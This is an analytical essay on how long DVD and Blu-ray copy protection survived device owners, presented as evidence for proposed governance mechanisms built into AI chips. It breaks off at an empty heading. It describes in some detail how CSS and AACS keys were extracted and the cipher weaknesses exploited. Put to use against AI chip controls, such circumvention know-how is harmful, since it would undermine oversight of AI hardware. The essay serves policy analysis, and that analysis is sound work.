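# How long hardware copy protection has lasted against device owners, and what that suggests for AI chips

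## What counts as breaking a protection that its owner holds?

Copy protection means the technical measures that film studios, game companies and broadcasters use to control what customers do with things they have already bought. Since the 1990s, the publisher has generally encrypted the film or game, and the maker of the player, console or set-top box has hidden the means of decrypting it inside the device. Such schemes are usually called digital rights management, or DRM. Five have left long public records: the Content Scramble System (CSS) on DVDs, the AACS system on HD DVD and Blu-ray, the HDCP encryption of the link between player and screen, the locks on game consoles, and Intel SGX, a protected region of PC processors that guarded 4K discs. These records now interest people outside entertainment because some proposals for governing AI would build hardware-enabled mechanisms into AI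 accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. These mechanisms would report or limit where or how a chip runs.

### The customer as adversary

Textbook cryptography has a sender, a receiver and an attacker. Doctorow (2004), in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, pointed out that copy protection has only two parties, because "the attacker is also the recipient". A customer who buys a disc and a player takes home the encrypted film, the cipher and, inside the player, the key. A stronger cipher doesn't change this, because the player still has to decrypt the film to show it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, had made the same argument about DVD software on PCs. He wrote that the key and the decrypted film are both, at some moment, in the memory of a computer whose owner can run a debugger, a program for inspecting other programs as they run. He granted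 that the scheme would hold if tamperproof hardware enclosed both the decryption and the screen, but he thought such hardware "largely a myth" and expected it only to delay people.

In *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good*, the legal scholar Wendy Seltzer (2010) observed that a publisher can't give the key to a customer it distrusts, so it entrusts the key to a "black box" that will play the film but not copy it. The publisher must then guard both the film and the key, and make the manufacturer obey the studio instead of the product's owner. This is why licences require players to be "robust" against modification by their users. Each output of the box also needs guarding, which is why HDCP exists.

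A cash machine is roughly a PC in a safe, and the bank that owns it wants its secrets to stay secret. The security engineer Ross Anderson contrasted this with products whose business models "make their customers the enemy", which gives the owner a reason to tamper, and sometimes the owner has a legal right to. In *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of his textbook, he also showed how much the reason matters. Early phone SIM cards had weak protection but no capable attackers, because someone who hacked his own SIM could only charge calls to his own account. Satellite television gave capable people a reason to attack. *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had picked up from British satellite channels for years, was encrypted in 1993, and nobody in Germany could buy it legally at any price, so many computer science and engineering students started looking for flaws.

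Such an attacker works at home with no guard watching and no deadline, and can buy another unit after ruining the first.

### The common parts

A publisher normally encrypts a film once with a content key, then supplies that key in a form that only licensed devices can unlock. Each device unlocks it with a device key, a secret that its maker received under licence. Because the two keys are separate, the publisher does not have to encrypt the film again for every customer. A device key may also be used to prove what the device is.

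Protecting games takes more than hiding keys, because a console's owner could change the software instead. On PCs in the 1980s, hobbyists ran games through a debugger and deleted the copy-protection checks. That experience is one reason, according to Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), why consoles and iPhones run only signed code, meaning programs with a digital signature that the device verifies before running them. The code that checks signatures must itself be verified, and this chain of checks ends in a hardware root of trust, usually a fixed secret and fixed first code inside the chip. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "a starting point that is implicitly trusted" in its glossary. The first code is in the boot ROM, which the factory fixes in the silicon and nobody can patch after sale.

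NIST's *Roots of Trust* project page says hardware is preferred because malware can't tamper with functions built into it. Keeping out malware is much easier than keeping out an owner. Anderson notes that secure boot doesn't need high-grade physical protection just to stop malware. An owner can open the case and try fault injection, or glitching, by disturbing a chip's power, clock or reset so that it skips an instruction or executes it wrongly, perhaps the one that checks a signature. Light can also cause faults. In 2002 Anderson and his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov reported inducing them in chosen transistors with a photographic flashgun mounted on a microscope.

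Two more parts matter once devices go online. In attestation, a chip signs a statement of what it is and what software it runs, and a remote server can check that statement before releasing a key. A trusted execution environment, such as Intel SGX, is a region of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner.

Revocation makes a compromised key useless for content or services released later. It can take few messages, as in the pay-TV system Eurocrypt. The system arranges its keys in a tree, with the master key at the top, group keys at the branches and one subscriber's key at each leaf. Every card holds the keys on the path from its leaf to the top. To cut off a leaked card, the operator broadcasts a new master key encrypted under the group key for the half of the tree that does not contain the card, so one message serves half the subscribers. It then replaces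 the group keys along the leaked card's path, encrypting each replacement so that only cards that have not been revoked can read it. With *n* subscribers, the tree has about log₂ *n* levels, and each level requires about two messages. Ten million subscribers make 24 levels, so the operator can change the key for all remaining subscribers with fewer than fifty messages.

Before revoking a key, though, the operator must find out which one leaked, and a pirate card may contain several. Revocation also doesn't protect discs already sold, so a disc bought last year will still open with last year's key.

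### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to open. Tamper-responsive hardware erases its secrets or disables itself when opened. Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone opened it, as did the "tattle-tale" containers that once carried paper keys. Such evidence achieves very little against an owner at home, since nobody else inspects the seal.

Tamper response can be very hard to defeat. Early bank security modules had lid switches that cut power to the key memory when the lid was opened. The IBM 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, wrapped its core in a membrane with four overlapping zig-zag conductors, so that a drill or blade would probably break a circuit and wipe the keys. Anderson and his students tried hard to break the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 and never found a physical attack, but they found sequences of legitimate commands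 that made its banking software leak PINs and keys.

The Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government proposed in 1993 with built-in access for the FBI, had a similar weakness. It attached to each message a field from which the FBI could recover the key, and protected that field with a 16-bit check value, which has only 65,536 possibilities. The cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could block the FBI's access without defeating the chip's tamper resistance, by trying message keys until one matched a field that was useless to the government.

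Strong tamper response also has drawbacks that would be hard to accept in a games console. A module that destroys its keys when frozen won't survive an aircraft hold at −40 °C, and some that Anderson's group bought on eBay arrived dead. Cheaper chips rely on a surface mesh that detects cuts only while the chip has power, so an attacker can turn the power off and drill through the mesh with an ion-beam machine that rents for about $100 an hour.

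Anderson's estimates of how well single chips resist attack rose and then fell. In 2001 he knew of nothing that could make a smartcard resist a skilled and determined attacker. By his second edition, he thought an attack might take a year and cost more than a million dollars, with no certainty of success. In 2019 he thought attackers were catching up, and suspected that the cost of cloning a card would fall to tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps to thousands. Tamper resistance is therefore best described by how much time and money an attack would take in a given year.

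### What people mean by "broken"

News reports call a protection "broken" after events with very different consequences. The mildest is the publication of a theoretical flaw. In 2011 three researchers described an attack on the cipher that protects European digital television. The attack needed a precomputed table of eight terabytes and was barely practical at the time. According to Anderson, pirates seem to have kept cloning smartcards instead.

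Extracting one secret is a more solid achievement, but its value depends on how widely that secret is shared. Someone who breaks a bank card can steal from one account, while pay-TV cards often carried a universal key, so the same laboratory work on one card could yield any number of counterfeits.

A protection can also count as broken when the public has a tool that defeats it. Schneier argued in 1999 that this takes only one capable person, who can write software that everyone else runs, as happened with CSS. Doctorow used this argument against the common defence that DRM need only stop average users. He said an average user can search for what an expert has already extracted, without cracking anything.

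A class break opens every device or disc of its kind with little extra effort. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) gives the example of door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and each lock must be picked separately, whereas a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may let one forged card open every room. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, an earlier paper by four Microsoft engineers (Biddle, England and colleagues), called the same weakness "break-once, break everywhere". It assumed that somebody would subvert individual devices under any system, and asked only whether the knowledge gained from one would open the rest. A pirate who holds a master key and sells cards has a class break even if no tool is in circulation. Public instructions for soldering a part into a console are not a class break if each owner still has to spend an evening doing the work.

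The last kind of break is one that the maker cannot repair. Pay-TV operators could repair many breaks by sending messages that legitimate cards executed as program code, which changed the cards already in people's homes and caused the pirates' imitations to fail. When that stopped working, they could issue new cards, but this cost several dollars per subscriber, so they didn't want to do it more than once a year. A maker cannot repair a flaw in the boot ROM of chips it has already made. Checkm8 was such a flaw in several generations of iPhone, and Apple could correct it only in new chips.

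### Copying a secret once or opening devices one at a time

Laboratories that certify smartcards account for this difference when they score attacks. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft guide for testing under the EU's certification scheme, divides the score into two parts. "Identification" covers the effort of devising and demonstrating the attack. "Exploitation" covers the effort of repeating it on another device, by a different attacker who has a written script from the first. For each part, the evaluator gives points for time, skill, knowledge of the design, access to samples, and equipment, then adds the two scores. A higher total means a harder attack. An attack lasting over a month earns five points for identification and eight for exploitation, so slow repetition counts for more than slow discovery. Slides from GlobalPlatform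 (2026), an industry body for secure chips, describe the same split.

Thiebeauld (2015) gave a sample rating for extracting an encryption key from a secure chip by statistically analyzing measurements such as the chip's power use.

| Factor | Devising the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | under a month (3) | under a day (3) |
| Skill | expert (5) | proficient (2) |
| Knowledge of the design | critical (6) | public (0) |
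| Sample chips | fewer than ten (0) | fewer than ten (0) |
| Equipment | specialised (3) | specialised (4) |
| Sum | 17 | 9 |

The total of 26 is "moderate" on the scale GlobalPlatform shows, where "high" begins at 31. The example is an illustration, not a measurement of a particular product, but it is realistic in showing that an attack that first takes an expert a month can then take a competent person a day.

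If every chip holds the same master key, ENISA's rule is that exploitation normally earns no points, because the script already contains the key and nobody has to touch a second chip. The guide also shows that key design affects which attacks are useful. An extraction that takes a week is useless if each card has its own key and the operator deactivates it within days of a reported loss, but an attack that takes a year may still be useful if the card holds a key for the whole system.

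Most real cases lie between the extremes. Anderson put the price of reverse-engineering at 30 cents per logic gate, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard of 100,000 gates. An attacker pays that once per design, and then only has to extract a card's memory to clone it. Giving each device its own key can make even that extraction unattractive. Each recent iPhone has its own key, stored in tiny fuses on the processor. An attacker can read the key by stripping the chip down layer by layer, but this destroys the phone, and the key doesn't work on any other phone.

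When the protected item is a film, someone who opens one player, however laboriously, can record the decrypted film and pass it on. Biddle and colleagues based their argument on how efficiently such copies spread. Individual keys and difficult hardware make the first copy harder to produce but don't stop it from being copied again. A lock on what a machine may do, however, has to be broken on each machine. A console owner who wants to run unsigned software has to get it running on his own console, even if his neighbour has already done so on his. For such locks, the effort and expense per device may matter as much as the date of the first success.

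### When the clock starts and stops

Doctorow told an audience at Microsoft that DRM systems are broken in minutes or days and rarely last months, but he was arguing a case and gave no dates. Biddle and colleagues had written that existing systems typically protect content for "months to years". They qualified this by adding that little of that content had interested anyone and that the same works were on sale unprotected. Neither estimate means much unless we know when the period starts and ends and what kind of break is being counted.

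The time to compromise is the interval from a protection's public release to a specified kind of break. The clock could instead start earlier, when the designers settle the specification, because flaws exist from then on and manufacturers begin to receive secrets. It could also start later, at wide sale, when there are enough owners, and enough worth copying, to attract attempts to break the protection. Some evidence supports the later start. Biddle and colleagues noticed that DVD protection was broken very soon after compression, storage and bandwidth had improved enough for people to share video, which suggests that demand affected the timing at least as much as the strength of the protection did.

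The iPhone 5c is another example of this, with firmer dates. Apple launched it in 2013. In March 2016 the director of the FBI maintained that the bureau could not unlock one without Apple's help, and Skorobogatov set out to prove him wrong. He had a working attack by August. The lock had lasted nearly three years from the phone's launch, and about five months from when a capable person had a reason to try breaking it.

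The end of a protection's life is no easier to date than its start. A private break may leave no trace for years, because those who profit from it keep quiet. The pirate Chris Cary paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's television cards, and neither party had reason to announce it. In a demonstrated break, the finders show it to others but withhold the method or the tool. A public break gives other people the method, the secret or the tool. Depending on the launch date and the kind of break counted, CSS lasted anywhere from zero to about three years. Anderson says experts knew of its weakness by launch, and free tools were circulating by November 1999. Sources also differ on the launch, which Anderson dates to 1996 and Seltzer to 1997.

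From here on, "time to compromise" means the time from launch to the first public working break, unless stated otherwise. Launch is the first retail sale of a product carrying the protection. A break is working if it extracts protected content from a product on sale or runs unauthorised code on one, and it is public once others can examine or use it. Dates for the specification, wide sale, a private break or an earlier demonstration appear beside the figure where they differ from the dates used to calculate it.

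The convention overstates how long a protection held against the best attacker of its day, because private breaks come before public ones, and outsiders can rarely determine by how much. If a protection has no public break, its age so far is only a minimum for how long it lasts. That minimum may reflect the protection's strength, or merely that nobody capable of breaking it had much to gain, as with the early SIM cards.

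## How did DVD encryption fail?

The Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003) describes CSS, the DVD encryption system, as a compromise between film studios, which feared perfect digital copies, and electronics companies, which needed films to sell with their new players. *Reply Decl. of John J. Hoy* (2000) dates CSS to July 1996 and the first licences to about 31 October of that year. Hoy was president of the DVD Copy Control Association, the industry body that licensed CSS and was then suing people who had published how it worked.

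### How a player unlocked a disc

Each film file on a DVD is encrypted with a title key. The disc also carries the title keys, encrypted with a disc key, and 409 copies of the disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. Player keys were this system's device keys. A manufacturer received one or a few of them under licence and hid them in a chip or a program.

To play a film, the player used one of its player keys to decrypt one of the 409 copies of the disc key. It then used the disc key to decrypt the title key, and the title key to decrypt the film. The disc also held a check value, the disc key encrypted with itself, so that a player could tell whether it had the right disc key or should try another of its player keys.

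PCs needed further protection because the data travelled from the drive to a program over a connection the owner could monitor. Before the drive would release anything, the program had to complete an authentication sequence with it, in which they exchanged encrypted messages starting from one of 32 initial keys. The exchange also produced a session key, which protected the disc and title keys on their way to the program. The computer scientist David Touretzky described this process in sworn evidence for one of the people Hoy's association was suing. He pointed out that an owner could let a licensed program unlock the drive and then switch to an unlicensed one, and the drive would keep supplying data (Touretzky 2001, *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement*).

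Every key was 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible keys. Hoy said that export laws in the United States and other industrialised countries prohibited longer keys.

The licence terms were meant to make up for the exposure of software players. Manufacturers had to obscure the keys and algorithms in their programs, could at first show them to only three employees, and faced damages of $1 million for each breach of the confidentiality rules. Stig Frode Mjølsnes and Håkon Styri, two experts who advised the Norwegian police, thought that a tamperproof hardware player would meet the needs of such a system but a software-only player would meet hardly any of them.

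### Autumn 1999

Much of the pressure on CSS came from people who wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, the free operating system. Linux had no DVD player because the CSS licence required secrecy and Linux programmers publish their source code. Some Linux programmers were trying to write a player through a mailing list called LiViD. In July 1999 a newcomer to the list asked why nobody had looked inside the Windows players. He had four installed, including one from a company called Xing, and each could play every encrypted disc he owned.

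Someone had already got films out of a Windows player without recovering any keys. *The Norwegian DVD case* (Skjæggestad, Stavang and colleagues, 2003), the appeal judgment, found that a Russian known as "Landy" had tapped decrypted film data from PowerDVD while it was playing a disc at the end of April 1999.

The keys and the algorithm came out in September. Kersey (1999), in *The Truth about the DVD Hack*, published an unconfirmed joint statement from two groups, Drink or Die and Masters of Reverse Engineering (MoRE). The groups said that a member of each had working decryption code by the middle of the month, and that neither had shared information with the other. The Norwegian courts traced MoRE's code to a person called "the nomad", who had reverse-engineered the Xing player. The appeal judges found that the player's keys were "more or less" unprotected. Drink or Die's tool probably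 depended on the same player, since the LiViD programmer Derek Fawcus confirmed on 2 October that both groups' code used the same key, according to the *Informal DeCSS History Timeline*.

Drink or Die released its program, Speed Ripper, on 23 September. It failed on some Warner films, including *The Matrix*. MoRE's program, DeCSS, followed on 6 October and worked on those too. Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, had combined the nomad's decryption code with authentication code by Fawcus and added a Windows interface so people with no special knowledge could use it. He also posted the source code that day by mistake and quickly took it down. On 25 October somebody posted it anonymously to LiViD, where anyone could study the cipher. Norwegian prosecutors later charged Johansen, and two courts acquitted him.

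Sources give different launch dates for DVD because players went on sale in Japan before the United States. Toshiba's *World's First DVD Player* dates the Japanese release of the company's first model to November 1996, and Sound & Vision's *Flashback 1997* dates the first American sales to March 1997.

| Break | Months after first sales in Japan | Months after first sales in the US |
|---|---|---|
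| Film data tapped from PowerDVD, April 1999 | 29 | 25 |
| Speed Ripper released, September 1999 | 34 | 30 |
| DeCSS released, October 1999 | 35 | 31 |

Despite its gaps, Speed Ripper could already decrypt films on sale, so the time to compromise was 34 months from the Japanese launch. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because Touretzky mentioned earlier programs that captured single frames from a PC's video card while a licensed player ran. These would also count as a public break, but he gave no dates for them.

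The attackers needed only a PC with a DVD drive, a copy of a software player and spare time. Drink or Die's programmer said he had the idea in late summer 1998 but didn't have a drive. Xing's licence terms forbade reverse engineering, but the attackers did it anyway.

Biddle and colleagues thought the timing reflected when people became able to share video. The Norwegian appeal judges thought copying was still impractical in 1999, when sending an uncompressed film over an ISDN line took about 12 days, a film could fill 8 gigabytes, and a DVD burner cost about 20,000 kroner. They concluded that the people developing unlicensed players were not mainly trying to pirate films, but wanted to watch them on Linux or resented the region codes that stopped discs bought in one part of the world from playing in another. That finding fits the LiViD programmers better than Drink or Die, a group that described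 itself as "warez bearz" ("warez" is slang for pirated software).

### From a trillion guesses to 65,536

The Norwegian programmer Frank Stevenson downloaded the anonymous posting on 25 October and published his first attack two days later. He told the United States District Court (2000) that he had soon seen serious weaknesses in the cipher. On 8 November, he described the flaws in full in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999).

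CSS generates a stream of seemingly random bytes from the key and combines it with the film data. The stream comes from two shift registers, simple circuits that each turn a starting state into a long sequence of bits. Two of the key's five bytes set the first register, the other three set the second, and the cipher adds the two outputs. In a sound cipher, an attacker would have to guess both parts at once, from 2¹⁶ × 2²⁴ = 2⁴⁰ combinations.

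Stevenson showed that an attacker could guess the first part by itself. Suppose the attacker knows six bytes of the stream because he knows what the film data there should be. He picks one of the 65,536 possible states of the first register and subtracts its output from the first three known bytes. If the guess is right, the remainder is the second register's output, and three bytes of it are enough to work out that register's state. He then runs both registers forward and compares the result with the other three known bytes. A wrong guess almost always fails to match. The search takes at most 2¹⁶ guesses, about 17 million times fewer than 2⁴⁰.

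Stevenson's next attack recovered player keys. All 409 encrypted copies on a disc contain the same disc key, so anyone with one working player key can decrypt that disc key and then know both the input and the output of the other 408 encryptions. CSS also scrambled keys in an extra step, but 256 trials were enough to undo it, and a search like the one in his first attack then recovered the player keys. Stevenson wrote that a competent programmer could use one player key to recover all 400 or so in five to ten minutes on an ordinary PC. In *More on CSS*, Stevenson (1999) reported a "deluge" of player keys shortly afterwards.

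The third attack worked backwards from the check value on the disc to the disc key, without a player key or any knowledge of the film. The attacker again tried the 65,536 states of the first register, each with 256 values for one intermediate byte and two for another, making 33,554,432 (2²⁵) combinations. A 450 MHz Pentium III, a good home computer of the day, did this in under 18 seconds.

At the same pace, a full search of 2⁴⁰ keys would take 32,768 times as long, or a little under seven days. The comparison is rough because the steps in the two searches differ, but it suggests that one home computer could have broken even a flawless 40-bit cipher in about a week. Stevenson had learned by email that others had already found disc keys by trying every possibility. The export rules therefore account for part of the weakness, but not all of it, because a 40-bit cipher need not fall to 2¹⁶ guesses.

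Hoy complained that critics of CSS had never reported its alleged weaknesses to the association. Few of them could have done so, because the association treated the algorithm as a trade secret and showed it only to licensees.

### Replacing the player keys

The designers had expected a player key to leak eventually. They planned to respond by pressing new discs without the copy of the disc key that the leaked key could open. This would stop both the pirate's tool and every honest customer's player that relied on the same key from working on new films. CSS couldn't cut off a single household, which pay-TV operators could do with a tree of keys, because players shared keys. There were only 409 keys for the whole world, and shops in the United States sold 349,482 players in 1997 alone.

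For a few days in October 1999, withdrawing the Xing key might still have hurt the attackers. Hoy tested the first release of DeCSS by blanking the Xing entry in the data read from a disc, and the copied film would not play. When he blanked all the other entries instead, it played, so DeCSS depended on that single key. Johansen took down his source code on 6 October because he feared the association would withdraw it.

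The danger passed quickly. On 9 October Brian Demsky, a programmer who had downloaded DeCSS, emailed Johansen roughly 400 player keys that he had worked out. By the end of the month Stevenson had given everyone else the means to work out keys too.

The studios withdrew the Xing key anyway. According to Touretzky, players that relied on it could not play new films. This affected Xing's customers rather than pirates, who could switch to another key. To shut out the pirates, the studios would have had to withdraw every key. A newsletter item that Assange (1999) passed on in *DVD cracks* described that result as "turning every hardware player sold so far into a pile of scrap iron".

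Even replacing every player and issuing 409 new keys would not have fixed DVD encryption. New discs would still have used the same cipher and the same kind of check value, so Stevenson's third attack would have recovered each disc key in seconds without any player key. By 2001, programs such as VobDec were attacking the title key directly, also without player keys. Fixing the encryption would have required a new cipher, and therefore new players and new discs.

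### Would secure hardware have been enough?

CSS had two separate faults, an exposed software player and a weak cipher, and it helps to imagine correcting one at a time.

If CSS had used a strong cipher but the same software players, the nomad would still have found the Xing key, and DeCSS would probably have appeared when it did. But Demsky could not have computed the other keys from the Xing key. Each time the studios withdrew a key, attackers would have had to break another player to open new discs. This would have gained the studios some time, though not against anyone who, like Landy, copied the film after decryption. The cryptographer David Wagner, a witness against the association, said that software players could not be secured against dedicated individuals even if CSS "had been designed properly", and Schneier agrees. AACS, the successor to CSS, had both a stronger cipher and replaceable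 keys.

The experts disagreed about the opposite case, a weak cipher in secure hardware. Mjølsnes and Styri believed that tamperproof players would be enough to protect the film. Stevenson wrote that the film would remain unprotected even if hardware kept the keys perfectly safe, because his third attack doesn't use them. It needs only the algorithm and what is on the disc.

That exception matters because Stevenson had the algorithm only thanks to the Xing player. If every DVD decoder had been a well-protected chip, somebody would first have had to reverse-engineer one or get the specification from a licensee. Anderson's figure of $30,000 for reverse-engineering a smartcard is far more than a hobbyist would spend but very little for a commercial pirate. A licensee could also have leaked the specification, since any company could become one by paying the annual fee and accepting the rules.

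Stevenson was therefore right that secure hardware alone would not have prevented CSS from being broken, although it might well have protected the studios' discs for more than 34 months. The software player largely determined when CSS was broken, and the weak cipher made the damage permanent. Hardware would have had to keep the algorithm secret in every model from every manufacturer for as long as anyone sold DVDs, because a single disclosure would have let people decrypt every disc ever pressed.

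## Did replaceable keys save HD DVD and Blu-ray?

HD DVD and Blu-ray, the rival successors to the DVD, roughly show what would have happened if CSS had used a strong cipher but kept the same exposed software players. Both formats used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which eight companies, including Disney, Sony, Microsoft and Intel, developed together. The first HD DVD films went on sale in April 2006 and the first Blu-ray films in June. The licensing body's specification, AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS)* (2012), lists "revocation of individual compromised devices' keys" among its aims, so the designers expected attackers to extract keys from some players.

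AACS replaced CSS's secret 40-bit cipher with AES, a published US government standard, using 128-bit keys. Before the launch, the computer scientist Dan Wallach said in IEEE Spectrum's *Loser* that this removed "one of the obviously dumb things from CSS". A home computer that could search all 2⁴⁰ CSS keys in a week would need about 3 × 10²⁶ weeks to search all 2¹²⁸ AACS keys, but the people who broke AACS did so without attacking the cipher.

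### How a disc shuts out one player

In the Eurocrypt pay-TV system, each card holds the keys on its own path up the tree, and the operator broadcasts replacements when a card's keys leak. A disc player may never go online, so, as Sui explained in *A Security Analysis of Some Physical Content Distribution Systems* (2008), it has to decrypt every disc with the keys it received at the start. AACS therefore reverses the key assignment, so that a player can work out every key in the tree except those on its own path.

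Suppose eight players, numbered 1 to 8, are at the bottom of a tree. Above them are four pairs, two halves and the top, making 15 positions, each with a key. Anyone who has the key at one position can compute the keys below it but not those above. Player 3 receives the keys at three positions just off its path to the top: player 4's own position, the pair 1–2 and the half 5–8. These give it 11 of the 15 keys. It can't compute the keys for its own position, the pair 3–4, the half 1–4 or the top.

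A player needs a disc's media key to unlock the film. To exclude player 3, the licensing body encrypts the media key under the key at player 3's position. Player 4 already has that key. Players 1 and 2 can compute it in one step from the key they have for the pair 3–4, and players 5 to 8 can compute it in two steps from the key they have for the half 1–4. All eight players except player 3 can therefore play the disc. Encrypting under the key for the pair 3–4 instead would exclude both players 3 and 4.

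This single tree can't exclude only players 1, 5 and 6, because they aren't all next to each other. AACS therefore gives each half and each pair of players a similar tree of keys of its own. One encryption then serves players 2, 3 and 4, and another serves 7 and 8. Each player in this small system would store seven keys, including one for discs that exclude nobody. A real AACS player stores 253, from which Sui inferred a tree of 22 levels, enough for about 4.2 million players.

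According to AACS LA, excluding a player takes 1.28 encryptions on average, and each encryption adds 16 bytes of key data to a disc. Excluding ten thousand players would add only about 200 kilobytes.

The specification lets a manufacturer give each device its own set of device keys or share one set among many. The news site CDRinfo quoted Michael Ayers of AACS LA as saying that every hardware player had its own set, so the licensing body could revoke one without affecting the others. But copies of the same version of a PC program shared a set, so revoking it after a leak would stop everyone who used that version from playing new discs.

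### What each key could open

The disc stores the encrypted copies of the media key in a table called the media key block. A player finds the entry that applies to it, uses its device keys to compute the processing key for that entry, and decrypts the media key with that processing key. It then combines the media key with the volume ID, a number in a part of the disc that home recorders cannot write, to compute the volume unique key. That key decrypts the title key, which decrypts the film.

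| Key | What someone else could open with it |
|---|---|
| Device keys | Every disc the player can play, until new discs exclude them |
| Processing key | Every disc with an entry encrypted under that key |
| Media key | Every disc that uses the same media key |
| Volume unique key | One release |
| Title key | One film, or one part of a release |

Publishing a more powerful key could also reveal more about its source. In the 2007 discussion thread *Processing Key, Media Key and Volume ID found!!!*, the hobbyist arnezami argued against releasing device keys because a media key would open just as many existing discs without revealing to AACS LA which player had leaked it.

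### Keys in the computer's memory

On 26 December 2006, someone using the name muslix64 posted a program called BackupHDDVD on Doom9, a forum for video hobbyists. According to Stanford University's *History*, the program could decrypt an HD DVD film if the user supplied the key. Muslix64 said such keys were fairly easy to find in a computer's memory. The first title keys appeared online on 13 January 2007, and a decrypted copy of the film *Serenity* reached a private file-sharing site the same day.

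The computer scientists Ed Felten and Alex Halderman followed events in a series on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. In January, *AACS*, a post in that series, reported that the software player WinDVD left the title key in memory after it finished playing a disc. Websites claimed to have keys for about fifty HD DVDs, roughly a third of those on sale at Amazon. Late that month, the licensing body confirmed that attackers had taken title keys from player software and that the breach affected both formats (CDRinfo, *AACS Confirms Hacks on high-definition DVD players*).

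Title keys open films one at a time, so arnezami looked for something more general. On 5 February he found the volume ID of *King Kong* by recording the data that passed between his drive and his PC. He had expected a random number, but most of it was the date and time of the disc's production. Because volume IDs were this easy to obtain, one media key could unlock every disc that shared it. On 11 February he announced that he had found a processing key in a copy of a player's memory. It worked on every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale, which made it a class break. Sui counted two such keys, while other accounts mention one. Sui also dated the extraction of device keys from WinDVD to 24 February.

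The time to compromise was about eight months, measured from the first HD DVD films to muslix64's program, or nearly nine if measured until other people published keys. CSS had lasted 34 months. The attackers needed a PC, a drive, a licensed player program and some discs, and none of them had to open a chip.

Mass piracy doesn't explain the speed very well. Ayers himself said that huge files and expensive blank discs made large-scale copying impractical. Some owners, like the Linux users of 1999, couldn't play their own discs on their computers. Felten and Halderman's video cards, for example, didn't meet the AACS rules for playing HD DVDs.

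### Replacing the keys

AACS LA could have revoked WinDVD's keys at once, but then new discs wouldn't have played for paying customers, so it waited for manufacturers to release free updates with new keys. Richard Doherty, a Microsoft director involved with AACS LA, said the technology allowed revocation overnight but the licence generally gave manufacturers 90 days (DVDBack23, *AACS LA talks about cracked keys*, 2007). Manufacturers needed some of that time to rebuild their programs. If they had changed only the keys, attackers could have repeated the same analysis to find the new ones (Princeton CITP, *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated*, 2007).

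Corel, which owned WinDVD, released its update on 6 April 2007. AACS LA announced that it had acted to "expire the encryption keys" in the affected programs. Sui and the Stanford history date the announcement to 16 April, but the Princeton post of 13 April refers to an announcement from the week before.

Sources also differ about when new discs began to exclude the old keys. The news report *HD DVD, Blu-ray protection in question after attacks* said that HD DVDs issued after 23 April would not play on the old software. The first releases identifiable by name were due on 22 May and included the *Matrix* trilogy. On 17 May, Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported that the Antiguan company SlySoft had already released a test version of its program AnyDVD HD that decrypted them, and someone had tried it on a *Matrix* set that shipped early.

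On 23 May somebody posted a processing key for the new discs in a comment on the Princeton blog. According to Sui, AACS LA did not revoke it until 7 September.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| BackupHDDVD, 26 December 2006 | WinDVD update, 6 April 2007 | 101 days |
| First processing key published, 11 February | Named discs that exclude it, 22 May | 100 days |
| WinDVD update, 6 April | AnyDVD HD opens the new discs, 17 May | 41 days |
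| Named discs go on sale, 22 May | Second processing key published, 23 May | 1 day |
| Second processing key published, 23 May | Its revocation, 7 September | 107 days |

Felten had guessed that attackers would need about three weeks from the release of the new software. They took 41 days, but the work itself probably took less time, because a player computes a new processing key only when it reads a disc that requires one, and hardly anyone had such a disc before the middle of May.

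The licensing body did much worse than Felten expected if we count from when the discs went on sale. In the 208 days from 11 February to 7 September, newly released discs were safe from a published processing key for one day. The figure rises to 30 days if some discs carried the new key block from 23 April, though AnyDVD HD shortened that period.

Two rounds are too few to establish a typical interval, and later rounds varied. In 2008, some new key blocks were broken within days of reaching the shops, while others lasted about six months before anyone published a way to open them.

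The Blu-ray companies added a second layer, BD+, which used a small virtual machine to run protection code. BD+ Technologies announced its release on 28 June 2007, and one analyst thought it would probably hold for ten years. According to Sui, SlySoft released its first update that defeated BD+ on 7 November, a little over four months after the announcement.

### Tracing the leaks

AACS LA can't normally tell which player a pirated film came from, so the designers included a form of traitor tracing to help it work out whose keys to revoke. A disc can carry several versions of certain scenes, with differences too small for a viewer to notice. Each player has extra secrets called sequence keys that let it decrypt only one version of each scene, so the combination found in a pirated copy points towards the player that produced it. Ten scenes with two versions each would give 1,024 combinations.

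In practice the studios barely used this. A February 2007 post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series reported that no disc the researchers had seen used sequence keys. Every disc also seemed to list the same 512 processing keys, and each player could compute exactly one of them. (Trees of 22 levels would explain the number 512, because the specification gives each device a 31-bit number and 512 such trees hold 2³¹ players.) The key that arnezami published therefore narrowed the search for his player to about 0.2% of all players. If different discs had used different sets of processing keys, he would have had to extract many keys to open them all, and each one he published would have narrowed the search further.

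The Princeton researchers called the omission a mystery. Some of their readers thought the studios hadn't yet worked out how to master such discs and pursue leaks. Another questioned the need for tracing when all the attackers were using the same two software players. That is a fair explanation for the first leaks, whose source was obvious. Varying the processing keys might not have delayed the attackers for long, because WinDVD's device keys came out 13 days after arnezami's discovery, and anyone with them could compute whatever processing key WinDVD needed.

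Tracing mattered more against SlySoft, which sold a program, AnyDVD HD, without publishing its keys. Sui believed that the program relied on leaked keys that AACS LA had not yet revoked and was probably still trying to identify. AACS LA later designed a new kind of media key block to take over from sequence keys, and added it to the specification in May 2009. Its stated advantages were better long-term tracing and an effectively unlimited capacity to respond to attacks, whereas the capacity of sequence keys was large but finite.

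### How much did revocation protect?

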